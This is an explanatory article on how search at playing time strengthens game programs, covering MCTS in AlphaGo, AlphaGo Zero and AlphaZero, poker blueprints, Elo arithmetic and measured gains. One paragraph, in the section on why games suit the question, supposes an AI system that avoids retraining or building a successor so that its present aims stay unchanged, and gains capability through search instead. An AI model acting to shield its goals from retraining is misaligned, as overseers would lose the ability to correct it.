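# Search at playing time in game programs, and what it shows about gaining capability without retraining

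## What does it mean to add search to a trained player?

Search is the computation a game-playing program does during play to examine possible continuations of the game before it chooses an action. Chess programs have worked this way for decades. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined enormous numbers of positions and rated them with a formula that people had written. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, combined search with neural networks that had learned the game from examples, and in October 2015 it beat the European champion Fan Hui five games to none. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), learned only from games against itself. In poker, Carnegie Mellon University's Libratus was the first program to defeat top human players at heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em.

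A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, which stay fixed once training ends. The amount of computation the program does during a game can still vary, from a few milliseconds per move to an hour.

### What the program has before the game begins

A Go program of this kind starts a game with two learned things. One is a policy, which *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) defines as a probability distribution over the legal moves in a position, written p(a|s) for action a in position s. AlphaGo's first policy network learned to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million recorded positions. On positions kept out of its training, it picked the human's move 57% of the time. A policy is something like a trained habit, because it ranks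 the moves without working out what would follow each one.

The other learned component is a value function, which estimates how well the game will end for a player from a given position. In AlphaGo a win counts +1 and a loss −1, and the value of a position is the average result if both sides keep choosing moves by a given policy. The optimal value function gives the result under perfect play by both sides, but nobody can compute it for a game the size of Go, so the network only approximates it. According to Silver and colleagues, a single evaluation by AlphaGo's value network came close to the accuracy of playing out the position many times with the program's best policy network, while using 15,000 times less computation.

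AlphaGo used separate networks for move probabilities and value. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the paper on AlphaGo Zero, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues combined them into one network that takes in the board and its recent history and outputs both. They also had this network play without search, evaluating each position once and choosing the move with the highest probability. A player like this is called a raw network.

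Poker programs can store their advance computations in a different form. Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, too many for any program to work through. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes the standard approach, which is to build a smaller version of the game, for instance one that allows only a few bet sizes, solve it, and map each situation in the real game to its nearest counterpart. Brown and Sandholm call the stored solution a blueprint. It serves as a policy, since it gives a probability for each action in each situation, but it need not involve a neural network. Search in poker then takes the form of subgame solving. Once play reaches some part of the game, the program computes a finer strategy for that part and fits it into the blueprint.

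### A position where the favourite loses

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is small enough to show in full the difference between a policy and a search. The squares are numbered from 1 to 9. X holds two opposite corners, O holds the centre, and it is O's turn.

```
 X | 2 | 3
---+---+---
 4 | O | 6
---+---+---
 7 | 8 | X
```

Suppose a trained player is playing O and has learned to prefer corners to edges, which is generally sound because a corner lies on three lines and an edge square on only two. Its policy gives a 35% probability to each free corner (3 and 7) and 7.5% to each of the four edge squares. Without search, O takes a corner, say 3.

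That move loses. O now threatens to complete 3-5-7, so X has to block at 7. But the block also gives X two threats, at 4 (to complete 1-4-7) and at 8 (to complete 7-8-9). O can stop only one, and X completes the other on the next move.

A search finds this with no further training. The program tries 3 on an internal copy of the board, follows the forced replies to the loss, and records −1 for the move. Corner 7 fails in the same way. Then it tries 2, which the policy rated at 7.5%. O now threatens 2-5-8, so X blocks at 8 and threatens 7. Each block creates the next threat, forcing moves at 7, 3, 6 and 4, until the board is full. The game is a draw, worth 0, so the program plays 2.

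The search leaves the policy unchanged. If the same position comes up in the next game with the search switched off, O will again play the corner and lose.

In noughts and crosses the search could read every line to the end. Silver and colleagues estimate the number of possible move sequences in a game as roughly b^d, where b is the number of legal moves in a typical position and d is the length of the game. That gives about 10^123 sequences for chess, with b around 35 and d around 80, and about 10^360 for Go, with b around 250 and d around 150. A search in these games has to skip almost all of the sequences, and the learned value function and policy guide which ones it skips. The program limits depth by stopping after some moves and using the value function's estimate in place of the rest of the game. It limits breadth by spending its effort on the moves that the policy rates highly. Limiting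 breadth can make the search miss a good move. In the noughts and crosses example, a search that ignored every move the policy rated below 10% would never have looked at square 2.

### The question, and why games suit it

Suppose, then, that the weights (or the blueprint) are frozen and only the computation during play grows. How much stronger does the player become?

The developer uses training compute once, to produce the weights or the blueprint, while the user needs inference compute at every move to apply them. AlphaGo's three main stages of network training took about three weeks, one day and one week, each on 50 graphics processors (GPUs). In play, the single-machine version used eight GPUs and 48 ordinary processors for about five seconds a move. By a rough count, training took as much GPU time as three million moves of play, excluding the computation used to generate the training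 games. A player without search also uses some inference compute, because it must evaluate its network once per move, but for AlphaGo's policy network that took about three thousandths of a second.

People who think about advanced AI care about the answer because it bears on whether a system can become more capable without changing its aims. On a common view, a trained system's weights hold whatever aims it has, along with its knowledge and skill. Further training may make the system more capable, but it changes the weights, and perhaps the aims with them. A system that had to retrain itself or build a successor to become more capable would therefore put its present aims at risk. Search seems to let a system become more capable by using more computation, without changing its weights or the aims they hold.

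Games are unusually well suited to measuring what search adds. A search has to work out the position that follows each move, and the rules of a board game determine this exactly. AlphaGo Zero's search used the rules of Go to generate the position after any sequence of moves and to score any game that reached its end. The result of a real game is equally clear, so no one has to judge the quality of the players' moves. Experimenters can also switch off the search and keep everything else the same, as Silver and colleagues did when they entered AlphaGo Zero's raw network in the same tournament as the full program. This would be impossible with a human player, because someone who thinks about a position for an hour also learns from it and cannot unlearn it afterward.

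### Elo ratings

In Go and chess the usual measure of strength is Elo, a rating scale that turns a gap in points into a prediction about results. For the stronger of two players,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. With a gap of 200 points the exponent is −0.5, and 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so the stronger player should score 1/1.316, or 76%. With a gap of 400 points the exponent is −1, and the expected score is 1/1.1, or 91%. Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten: 10 to 1 at 400 points, 100 to 1 at 800. (Both AlphaGo papers print the formula with the constant e where the 10 should stand. That version would make a gap of 230 points worth 64%, whereas Silver and colleagues give 79%, which fits base 10.)

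A gap as large as the 2,130 points between AlphaGo Zero and its raw network is hard to establish by direct play, because the weaker side would almost never win. The rating program instead fits all the results of a tournament at once, so it can estimate a large gap from games against opponents of intermediate strength. Ratings are also meaningful only within the group of players that produced them, and they can drift when programs from one family play mainly against each other. Silver and colleagues' calculation included AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, the champion it beat in 2016, because the ratings would otherwise have been unrealistically high.

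### Big blinds, equilibrium and exploitability

Poker players measure their results by winnings rather than hands won, because the amount at stake varies from hand to hand. They count in big blinds. The big blind is the larger of the two bets that players must post before they see any cards. A win rate of 5 bb/100 means winning an average of five big blinds per hundred hands, or five dollars at a table with a one-dollar big blind. Research papers often use thousandths of a big blind per hand, ten of which equal 1 bb/100. For comparison, *DeepStack* (2017), a paper on another poker program, notes that a player who folds every hand loses one big blind in half the hands and half a big blind in the other half, or 75 bb/100. The paper also shows why short matches reveal little. Each player starts each hand with 200 big blinds, so a player can win or lose as much in one hand as someone with an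 edge of 5 bb/100 earns on average in 4,000 hands.

A strategy that beats one opponent may lose badly to another, so poker researchers also ask how a strategy would do against the worst possible opponent for it. Their reference point is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each option at random with probability one third. Every strategy breaks even on average against a player who does this. More generally, in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average against any opponent, provided that the rules favour neither side or the players take turns in the better seat.

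Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that guarantee. Brown and Sandholm define it as how much worse the strategy does against its best possible opponent than an equilibrium strategy would do. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) describes a player who chooses rock 25% of the time, paper 60% and scissors 15%. If each round is worth one point, an opponent who always plays rock loses an average of 0.45 points a round, while one who always plays paper gains 0.10. Always playing scissors beats paper 60% of the time and loses to rock 25% of the time, for an average gain of 0.35, and no strategy does better. An equilibrium strategy would lose nothing on average, so this player's exploitability is 0.35 points a round.

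The same player shows why a less exploitable player doesn't always win more. Against someone who always plays rock, the 25/60/15 player wins an average of 0.45 points a round, while the equilibrium player, which can't be exploited, averages zero. So a poker program that starts winning more money from a weak opponent may not have moved closer to equilibrium, and moving closer may reduce its winnings.

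To compute exploitability exactly, a program must find the best response to every part of a strategy, which it can do in a small game. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on adapting to particular opponents, uses Leduc hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck and 936 distinguishable situations, and computes an equilibrium to within a millionth of a unit. Full no-limit hold'em is far too large for this, so researchers judge programs that play it mostly by their winnings in matches, over enough hands to average out the luck of the cards.

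## How does Monte Carlo tree search choose a better move than the network that guides it?

A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, so there are about 62,500 possible sequences of two moves. AlphaGo Zero ran only 1,600 simulations for each move of its training games, and it used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) to choose which sequences to explore. Rémi Coulom named the method in 2006. "Monte Carlo" refers to random sampling, because Go programs of that time judged a position by playing fast, partly random games from it to the end and averaging the results. AlphaGo Zero kept the tree search but did not use these random games.

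### One simulation, step by step

The tree begins as a single position, the one on the board, which programmers call the root. Each simulation walks down from the root through positions already in the tree until it reaches a new one, and adds that one. For every legal move a in every position s of the tree, the program stores four numbers, which Silver and colleagues write as follows:

- P(s, a), the prior, is the probability that the network's policy gives to the move.
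- N(s, a), the visit count, is the number of simulations that have passed through the move.
- W(s, a) is the sum of the evaluations that those simulations brought back.
- Q(s, a) is their average, W divided by N.

N, W and Q all start at zero.

The simulation begins with selection. At each position on the way down, the program takes the move with the highest Q + U, where

```
U(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √( Σ_b N(s, b) ) / ( 1 + N(s, a) )
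```

The sum over all legal moves b in position s is the total number of visits to those moves. The constant c sets the weight of U relative to Q. AlphaGo used c = 5, and the developers of AlphaGo Zero tuned its search settings automatically. Q is high for moves that have turned out well so far. U is a bonus for moves that the policy rates highly and the search has rarely visited. Each visit to a move raises the denominator and lowers that move's bonus, while a visit to any other move raises the bonus slightly. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill and colleagues, 2020) describes the formula as handcrafted and loosely inspired by research on gamblers who must choose between slot machines with unknown payouts. *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) still presents this kind of selection as part of the standard framework.

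Selection ends at a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates it once, producing a probability for each legal move and a value v between −1 and +1. The program adds the position to the tree (expansion) and stores the probabilities as the priors of its moves. If the game is over at that position, the rules determine the result.

In the last step, backup, the program carries v back up the path to the root. For each move on the path, it adds 1 to N, adds v to W and recalculates Q. The program flips the sign of v at each level, because a good position for Black is bad for White. Each Q therefore measures how good a move is for the player who makes it, and on the opponent's turns the selection rule favours replies that are good for the opponent. Without this flip, the search would recommend moves that work only if the opponent blunders.

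### Four simulations by hand

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C. The policy gives them priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the raw network would play A. Every simulation through A returns −0.2, every one through B returns +0.3 and every one through C returns 0, all from the point of view of the player choosing the move. Let c be 1.

The formula as printed makes every U zero before the first visit, so the example counts the root's evaluation as one visit in the total. The four choices would be the same without this extra visit, provided the opening tie goes to A. Each cell of the table shows Q + U.

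| Simulation | √ of total visits | A | B | C | Move taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | √1 = 1 | 0 + 0.6 × 1/1 = **0.600** | 0 + 0.3 × 1/1 = 0.300 | 0 + 0.1 × 1/1 = 0.100 | A |
| 2 | √2 = 1.414 | −0.2 + 0.6 × 1.414/2 = 0.224 | 0 + 0.3 × 1.414/1 = **0.424** | 0 + 0.1 × 1.414/1 = 0.141 | B |
| 3 | √3 = 1.732 | −0.2 + 0.6 × 1.732/2 = 0.320 | 0.3 + 0.3 × 1.732/2 = **0.560** | 0 + 0.1 × 1.732/1 = 0.173 | B |
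| 4 | √4 = 2 | −0.2 + 0.6 × 2/2 = 0.400 | 0.3 + 0.3 × 2/3 = **0.500** | 0 + 0.1 × 2/1 = 0.200 | B |

The visits now stand at 1, 3 and 0. The program plays B, the most visited move, so four simulations have overturned the network's ranking of A first without changing any weights. The policy rated A above B from the root position alone, whereas the search applied the value function to the positions that A and B lead to, and those after B scored better.

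A's bonus keeps growing while B receives the visits, and in the fifth simulation the search chooses A, which scores 0.471 to B's 0.468. The search first visits C in the sixteenth or seventeenth simulation, depending on how the program breaks a tie. After 1,600 simulations B would hold about 96% of the visits, A about 3% and C less than 1%, with all three scores close to 0.31. Scores level out in this way in general. Grill and colleagues proved that the visit shares track the solution of a certain optimisation problem, and *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes that solution simply as the split at which every move has the same score. The influence of the priors also weakens, roughly with the square root of the number of simulations, so a long search depends mostly on Q.

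The example is unrealistic in that its evaluations never change. In a real search, the second simulation through B continues to one of the opponent's replies and evaluates the resulting position. Suppose the reply is strong and simulation 3 returns −0.5. B's average falls to (0.3 − 0.5)/2 = −0.1, and in simulation 4 the scores are 0.4 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.2 for C, so the program goes back to A. A refutation several moves deep can therefore change the choice at the root, even if the network's first evaluation of the move gave no sign of it.

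### Why the program plays the most visited move

Silver and colleagues had AlphaGo play the most visited move rather than the one with the highest average value, because visit counts are less sensitive to outliers. One or two evaluations that are too high can give a move a high average, but it collects hundreds of visits only if that average holds up as the search looks further. When the most visited move and the highest-valued move differed, AlphaGo searched for longer.

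Counting visits also has drawbacks. Grill and colleagues point out that when a search finds a strong continuation late, the counts may take many more simulations to reflect it. They also note that counts are coarse in a short search. After four simulations, for example, a move's share of visits can only be a multiple of one quarter.

### Cutting the tree down

The policy limits the breadth of the search through the bonus U. An unvisited move has Q = 0, so its whole score is c × P × √(total visits). If c is 1 and the leading move scores about 0.3, as in the example, a move needs a prior of about 0.3 / √1,600 = 0.0075 to have been tried even once after 1,600 simulations. If the policy spread its probability evenly over 250 moves, each would have a prior of only 0.004. A trained policy gives most of its probability to a few moves, so the great majority have priors below 0.0075 and are never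 tried.

This is less strict than ignoring every move below a fixed probability, which would have permanently excluded the drawing move in the noughts and crosses example. The square root keeps growing, so the search will eventually try any move with a prior above zero if it runs long enough. How long that takes depends on how badly the policy underrates the move.

The value function limits how deep the search goes, but the depth is uneven because the tree grows most where the search visits most often. In the example, 96% of the simulations would explore what follows B, and the program would have little information about what follows C.

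A search this selective can work with few positions. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied the method to chess in a program named AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. AlphaZero won a match against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

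### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo, the 2016 program, used more machinery for the same steps. Besides its separate policy and value networks, it used a playout to judge each new position: a quick game to the end in which a much simpler policy chose the moves for both sides. This fast policy needed two millionths of a second per move, about 1,500 times less than the policy network, but it matched the human expert's move only 24% of the time. AlphaGo combined the two judgements as

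```
V = (1 − λ) × v + λ × z
```

where v is the value network's estimate, z is the result of the playout (+1 or −1) and λ is 0.5. If the value network gave +0.2 and the playout ended in a win, the position counted as +0.6. If the playout ended in a loss, it counted as −0.4.

A single playout is poor evidence, but a search averages thousands of them. Playouts and the value network also tend to err in different ways, because the network approximates the result of strong play, while a playout gives the exact result of a game between weak players. The version of AlphaGo that weighted the two equally won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one.

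AlphaGo's developers had two policy networks, one trained to predict human moves and a second that they had trained further by having it play for wins. Without search, the second beat the first in more than 80% of their games, yet AlphaGo played better when the first supplied the priors. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas training for wins concentrates the probability on a single best one. If so, the second network guided the search less well because it steered it towards too few moves, and a search can only compare moves that it tries.

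AlphaGo Zero simplified nearly all of this. It merged the two networks and dropped the playouts, which left the value output as the only estimate of an unfinished game. AlphaGo added a position to its tree only after the number of visits to the move leading there passed a threshold, which was set at 40 and adjusted as the program ran. AlphaGo Zero added a position on the first visit. Its network also did not use the hand-designed features that AlphaGo's networks received. In a comparison on identical training games, merging the two networks made move prediction slightly less accurate but value estimates more accurate, and the resulting player was around 600 Elo stronger.

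### Training the network to imitate the search

Silver and colleagues call MCTS a "policy improvement operator", where an operator is a procedure that turns one policy into another. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition: the new policy must do at least as well as the old one from every position and better from at least one, unless the old policy is already optimal. The paper lists MCTS as a prominent example.

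AlphaGo Zero turns the result of a search into a policy by giving each move at the root a probability proportional to N^(1/τ), where N is the move's visit count and τ is a setting called temperature. With τ = 1, the visits of 1, 3 and 0 become probabilities of 25%, 75% and 0. With τ = 0.5 they become 10%, 90% and 0, and as τ approaches zero all the probability goes to B. Choosing moves by the original priors gives an average value of 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0 = −0.03, while choosing by the search probabilities at τ = 1 raises it to 0.25 × (−0.2) + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.175.

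That gain depends on the evaluations being right. If A were really worth +0.3 and B −0.2, the same search would have lowered the average from 0.12 to −0.075. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states that the search improves the policy as long as its value estimates are accurate enough. *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka et al., 2022) notes that a short search can also fail if it leaves some moves at the root unvisited. C could have been the best move, and four simulations would not have revealed it. Calling the search a policy improvement "operator" therefore describes what usually happens in AlphaGo Zero, but a formal guarantee needs stronger assumptions.

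AlphaGo Zero's training feeds this improvement back into the weights. The network starts with random weights and plays against itself, running a search of 1,600 simulations, about 0.4 seconds, for each move. For every position the program stores the search probabilities π and, once the game is over, the result z (+1 or −1 for the player to move). Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

```
loss = (z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) × log p(a) + a small penalty on large weights
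```

The squared term pulls the value v toward the actual result, and the sum pulls the network's probabilities p toward those of the search. In the worked example, the sum starts at 1.03 (with natural logarithms) and reaches its minimum of 0.56 when p equals π, at which point the network gives B a probability of 75% before any search. The next round of self-play uses the new weights, so its searches start from better priors and values and can produce better targets.

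Without added randomness, this loop could settle on a few moves and never test the rest. During self-play the program therefore mixes random noise into the priors at the root, with a weight of one quarter, and for the first 30 moves of each game it draws its move at random according to the visit counts. A new version of the network replaces the current best one for self-play only if it beats it in more than 55% of 400 games, with both sides using search. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated a single network continually.

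AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. By the end, the network had learned from the searches made in those games, so comparing the network alone with the full program measures what one more search adds to a network already trained to imitate search.

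## How much strength did tree search add in Go and chess?

In 2016 DeepMind ran a tournament between AlphaGo, several older Go programs and versions of AlphaGo with parts switched off. One of these versions did no search and simply played the policy network's preferred moves. Every version ran on one machine with 48 ordinary processors and eight GPUs, with up to five seconds a move, except for a distributed version that ran on many machines. Silver and colleagues reported these ratings:

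| Version of AlphaGo | Policy network | Value network | Playouts | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed (1,202 processors, 176 GPUs) | yes | yes | yes | 3140 |
| Full program, one machine | yes | yes | yes | 2890 |
| No value network | yes | no | yes | 2416 |
| No playouts | yes | yes | no | 2177 |
| No policy network | no | yes | yes | 2077 |
| Value network only | no | yes | no | 1655 |
| Policy network, no search | yes | no | no | 1517 |
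| Playouts only | no | no | yes | 1457 |

Search on one machine raised the policy network's Elo rating from 1517 to 2890. With a gap of 1,373 points, the network alone would be expected to score about one point in 2,700 games against the full program. Distributing the search across several machines added another 250 points.

The starting point of 1517 somewhat overstates the gain from search, because it is the rating of the network that imitated human players. DeepMind had trained a version of that network further on wins, and this version was stronger without search. It won more than 80% of its games against the imitating network, which corresponds to a lead of at least 240 points. Against Pachi, an open-source Go program, the imitating network won 55% of its games and the further-trained one won 85%, a difference of about 270 points. Measured from the further-trained network, DeepMind's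 best player without search, the gain was closer to 1,100 points.

AlphaGo nevertheless searched better with the imitator's priors, so a network's strength without search is a poor guide to how much it will help a search. Speed also matters. Silver and colleagues tried a larger policy network that looked at each position in all eight rotations and reflections and averaged the results. Without search, it won 69% of its games against AlphaGo's usual policy network. Inside AlphaGo's search, it won only 5%, because each evaluation took almost twelve times as long, so the search covered far fewer positions. A smaller, faster network won 36% without search and 53% with it.

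The bottom row of the ratings table shows AlphaGo with neither network. It searched for five seconds a move, using a simple pattern-matching formula for its priors and playouts to judge positions. It rated 60 points below a network that evaluated the position once without searching, and the network won 78% of their direct games. Search with poor guidance was therefore no stronger than good guidance without search. Adding the policy network to the same search raised its rating by 959 points, adding the value network raised it by 620, and adding both raised it by 1,433.

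### Each doubling of the hardware bought less

Silver and colleagues also varied the hardware while keeping the thinking time at two seconds a move. Even the smallest version, with a single GPU, was rated 2181, which is 664 points above the raw network. The last column below divides each gain by the number of doublings in that step, so that the steps can be compared.

| GPUs | Elo | Gain | Gain per doubling |
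|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 2181 → 2738 | 557 | 557 |
| 2 → 4 | 2738 → 2850 | 112 | 112 |
| 4 → 8 | 2850 → 2890 | 40 | 40 |
| 64 → 112 (distributed) | 2937 → 3079 | 142 | 176 |
| 112 → 176 (distributed) | 3079 → 3140 | 61 | 94 |
| 176 → 280 (distributed) | 3140 → 3168 | 28 | 42 |

Returns shrink within each half of the table but jump back up when the program moves to many machines, which suggests that the steep fall on one machine is partly due to the set-up. The GPUs evaluated the networks, while ordinary processors ran the playouts. In the first three rows, the number of GPUs grows while the program keeps the same 48 processors and 40 search threads (lines of simulation running in parallel), so extra GPUs soon added less. In the distributed rows, the numbers of GPUs, processors and threads all grow.

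A second series supports this reading. DeepMind kept the number of GPUs at eight and raised the number of threads from 1 to 32, and the rating rose from 2203 to 2867. The five doublings added 190, 171, 101, 113 and 89 points, so the gains still declined, but gradually.

The tables can't show how much strength the program gained from three extra seconds a move. One tournament allowed five seconds a move and the other allowed two, but oddly, the ratings are the same in both: 2890 for the full program on one machine and 3140 for the distributed program.

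### AlphaGo Zero: 3,055 without search, 5,185 with it

The most often quoted comparison comes from the 2017 AlphaGo Zero paper. Silver and colleagues entered the final network, trained for 40 days, in a tournament twice: once with search, at five seconds a move on four of Google's neural-network chips (TPUs), and once without search. The other main entrants were three earlier programs: AlphaGo Fan, the distributed program that had beaten Fan Hui; AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol; and AlphaGo Master, a close relative of AlphaGo Zero whose training had started from human games.

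| Program | Hardware | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's raw network | one evaluation a move | 3,055 |

The raw network is rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which searched on 176 GPUs, so two years of better training methods had made the network nearly as strong with a single evaluation as that program was with search. Search added 2,130 points to the raw network, slightly more than the 2,041-point gap between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Zero.

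Under the Elo formula, a gap of 2,130 points means odds of 10^(2,130/400), or about 211,000 to 1, in favor of AlphaGo Zero over its raw network. Nobody has observed odds that long in actual games. A Go game lasts about 150 moves, and AlphaGo Zero makes about 75 of them. At five seconds each, it would have to play for two and a half years before the raw network could be expected to win once.

The figure is, in effect, the product of the odds at each step in a chain of opponents. By their ratings, AlphaGo Fan is a 1.7 to 1 favourite over the raw network, AlphaGo Lee is 31 to 1 over AlphaGo Fan, AlphaGo Master is 627 to 1 over AlphaGo Lee, and AlphaGo Zero is 6.6 to 1 over AlphaGo Master. Multiplied together, these come to about 211,000 to 1.

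The rating gap between AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero is much better supported than the gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master. In a separate match with two hours of thinking time each, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11, which implies a gap of 363 points, close to the 327 in the ratings. The gap between Lee and Master is harder to measure because it implies odds of 627 to 1, so even a thousand games would produce only one or two upsets. When one side wins every game, the results set only a minimum for the gap. For example, after its first three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, which statistically rules out only gaps below about 600 points. DeepMind's rating program uses a Bayesian method, which starts from an assumption about how large gaps tend to be, and with so few upsets that assumption partly determines the estimate.

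### Do ratings among related programs exaggerate the gap?

DeepMind included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to keep the ratings realistic, but neither match involved AlphaGo Master or AlphaGo Zero. The top 1,446 points of the scale, from AlphaGo Lee upwards, are therefore not anchored by any games against humans.

The gap in strength between a network and the same network with search may also overstate how much search helps against other opponents. When AlphaGo Zero plays against its own raw network, the first reply its search examines is the one the opponent will play. It also has the raw network's assessment of each position, plus whatever the search adds. Against an unrelated program, which would play differently and make different mistakes, it would lose the first advantage and perhaps part of the second.

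Elo also has the drawback of summing up each player in a single number, which can predict a raw network's results badly, as it did in the 2016 tournament. Silver and colleagues published the results of individual pairings, so the table compares the 1517-rated policy network's actual scores with the scores the ratings predict.

| Opponent of the raw policy network | Opponent's Elo | Predicted score | Actual score (95% interval) |
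|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo without its policy network | 2077 | 4% | 48% (33–65) |
| Crazy Stone, a commercial program | 1929 | 9% | 8% (5–14) |
| AlphaGo with playouts only | 1457 | 59% | 78% (71–84) |
| Pachi | 1298 | 78% | 55% (47–62) |
| Fuego, an open-source program | 1148 | 89% | 65% (55–73) |

In the first row, the raw network broke even with a program rated 560 points above it. It also did much worse than predicted against two weak outsiders. Its rating of 1517 averages over these discrepancies, so different opponents would have produced a different rating.

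The same results can be used to avoid the problem by measuring both versions of AlphaGo against one unrelated program. Crazy Stone is the best candidate because it was strong enough to beat the raw network most of the time. The raw network won 8% of its games against Crazy Stone, which puts it about 420 points below. The full program on one machine won practically every game, with a 95% interval of 97% to 100%, which puts it at least 600 points above. Search therefore added at least 1,000 points, or about 900 if the raw network's true win rate was at the top of its interval, which is still most of the reported 1,373.

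The full program's rating still seems to have been a little high. When Crazy Stone received a four-stone handicap, AlphaGo won 77% of the games, compared with the 89% expected from the ratings. That win rate corresponds to a gap of about 210 rating points instead of 364.

The AlphaGo Zero paper gives the tournament's ratings but no table of individual pairings, so nobody can repeat this check on the 2,130-point gap. There is no reasonable doubt that search made AlphaGo Zero far stronger, but the exact size of the gap is much less certain, and the evidence on related programs suggests that 2,130 points is an overestimate.

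### Darkforest, with and without search

Darkforest, a Go program that Tian and Zhu built at Facebook AI Research, allows a more direct test. In *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (2016), they describe training three versions of a policy network on human games and playing each with and without MCTS. The versions, from weakest to strongest, are darkforest, darkfores1 and darkfores2.

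Their search differed from AlphaGo's in two ways. It had no value network, so it judged positions by playouts that followed hand-written rules. It also used the policy to shortlist moves, rather than to give promising moves a bonus. It added moves to the shortlist in order of probability until their combined probability reached 80% or the list reached a maximum length, and it ignored the rest.

The first results below used 1,000 simulations per move and a shortlist of at most 20 moves. The Elo columns are converted from the winning percentages with the usual formula.

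| Network | Wins with search against the same network without it | In Elo | Wins against Pachi, without → with search | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| darkforest | 84.8% | 299 | 71.5% → 91.2% | 246 |
| darkfores1 | 74.0% | 182 | 88.7% → 92.0% | 66 |
| darkfores2 | 62.8% | 91 | 94.3% → 95.2% | 32 |

For all three networks, search seems to add more strength against the same network without search than against a different program. Tian and Zhu also tried shortlists of five and three moves, which makes nine comparisons at 1,000 simulations, and seven show the same pattern. The two exceptions both involve darkfores2, which by then was beating Pachi in more than 97% of games, so the estimate depends on a handful of losses.

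The true gains against Pachi were probably smaller still, because Tian and Zhu let Pachi keep computing during its opponent's turn in the games without search but turned this feature off in the games with search. A smaller network of theirs won 43.3% of its games against Pachi with the feature on and 55.7% with it off.

The table also shows that better networks gained less from the same search. The pattern held with 5,000 simulations and a shortlist of five, when the three networks won 96.8%, 94.3% and 82.3% of games against themselves without search. AlphaGo Zero seems to be an exception, since its network was far better and search added far more. The difference is probably due to the value function. Darkforest's playouts stayed crude as its policy improved, so the search became less able to correct the network. AlphaGo Zero's training improved the policy and the value function together.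 Its search was also larger, since five seconds at the speed of its training games would allow about 20,000 simulations.

Games against people avoid the problem of related programs. On the KGS Go server, where advanced amateurs rank from 1 dan upwards, darkfores2 held a stable 3 dan without search and a stable 5 dan with 75,000 simulations a move, which took 13 seconds on 44 GPUs. Silver and colleagues put one dan on that server at roughly 230 Elo points, so search added about 460 points against human opponents. The AlphaGo version closest to Darkforest in design, with a policy network and playouts but no value network, rated 899 points above its raw network in DeepMind's tournament. The programs differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but the larger gain again came where more of the opponents were related programs.

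In Tian and Zhu's experiments, cutting the list of candidate moves from 20 to three raised darkforest's score against its raw network from 84.8% to 91.6%, because the search could follow good lines further. But the list sometimes left out the one local move that would save or kill a group of stones, and no number of simulations could then find it.

### More thinking time in chess and shogi

DeepMind also measured how AlphaZero's strength in chess and shogi (Japanese chess) grew with thinking time. The 2017 preprint by Silver and colleagues plots the ratings of AlphaZero and Stockfish in chess, and of AlphaZero and Elmo, a champion program, in shogi. Each plot sets the rating of Stockfish or Elmo at 40 milliseconds a move to zero. In both games, AlphaZero's rating rose faster than the other program's as thinking time increased. The preprint doesn't include a table of the values.

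This surprised people who knew computer chess, where earlier programs using MCTS had been much weaker than those using alpha-beta search, the method Stockfish and Elmo use. Alpha-beta assumes that each side plays its best move according to the evaluations at the ends of the lines, and skips lines that cannot affect the result. The value of a move therefore depends on a single evaluation deep in the tree, and if a neural network has badly misjudged that position, the error carries through to the move's value. MCTS averages many evaluations, and Silver and colleagues suggest that the network's errors then tend to cancel out.

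Elo gains in chess are hard to compare with those in Go, because strong chess players draw so often. In the 2017 match at one minute a move, AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. *Truth from Zero* (2017) points out that this lopsided 64–36 score amounts to only 100 Elo points. In shogi, where draws are rare, AlphaZero scored 91 out of 100 against Elmo, or about 400 points. *Truth from Zero* also reports that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero rated more than 1,500 points above the best humans in Go and shogi, but that AlphaZero was less than 700 points above them in chess. If perfect play in chess leads to a draw, as most experts believe, even a perfect player could not score much above half against a very good one, so its rating would be only a little higher.

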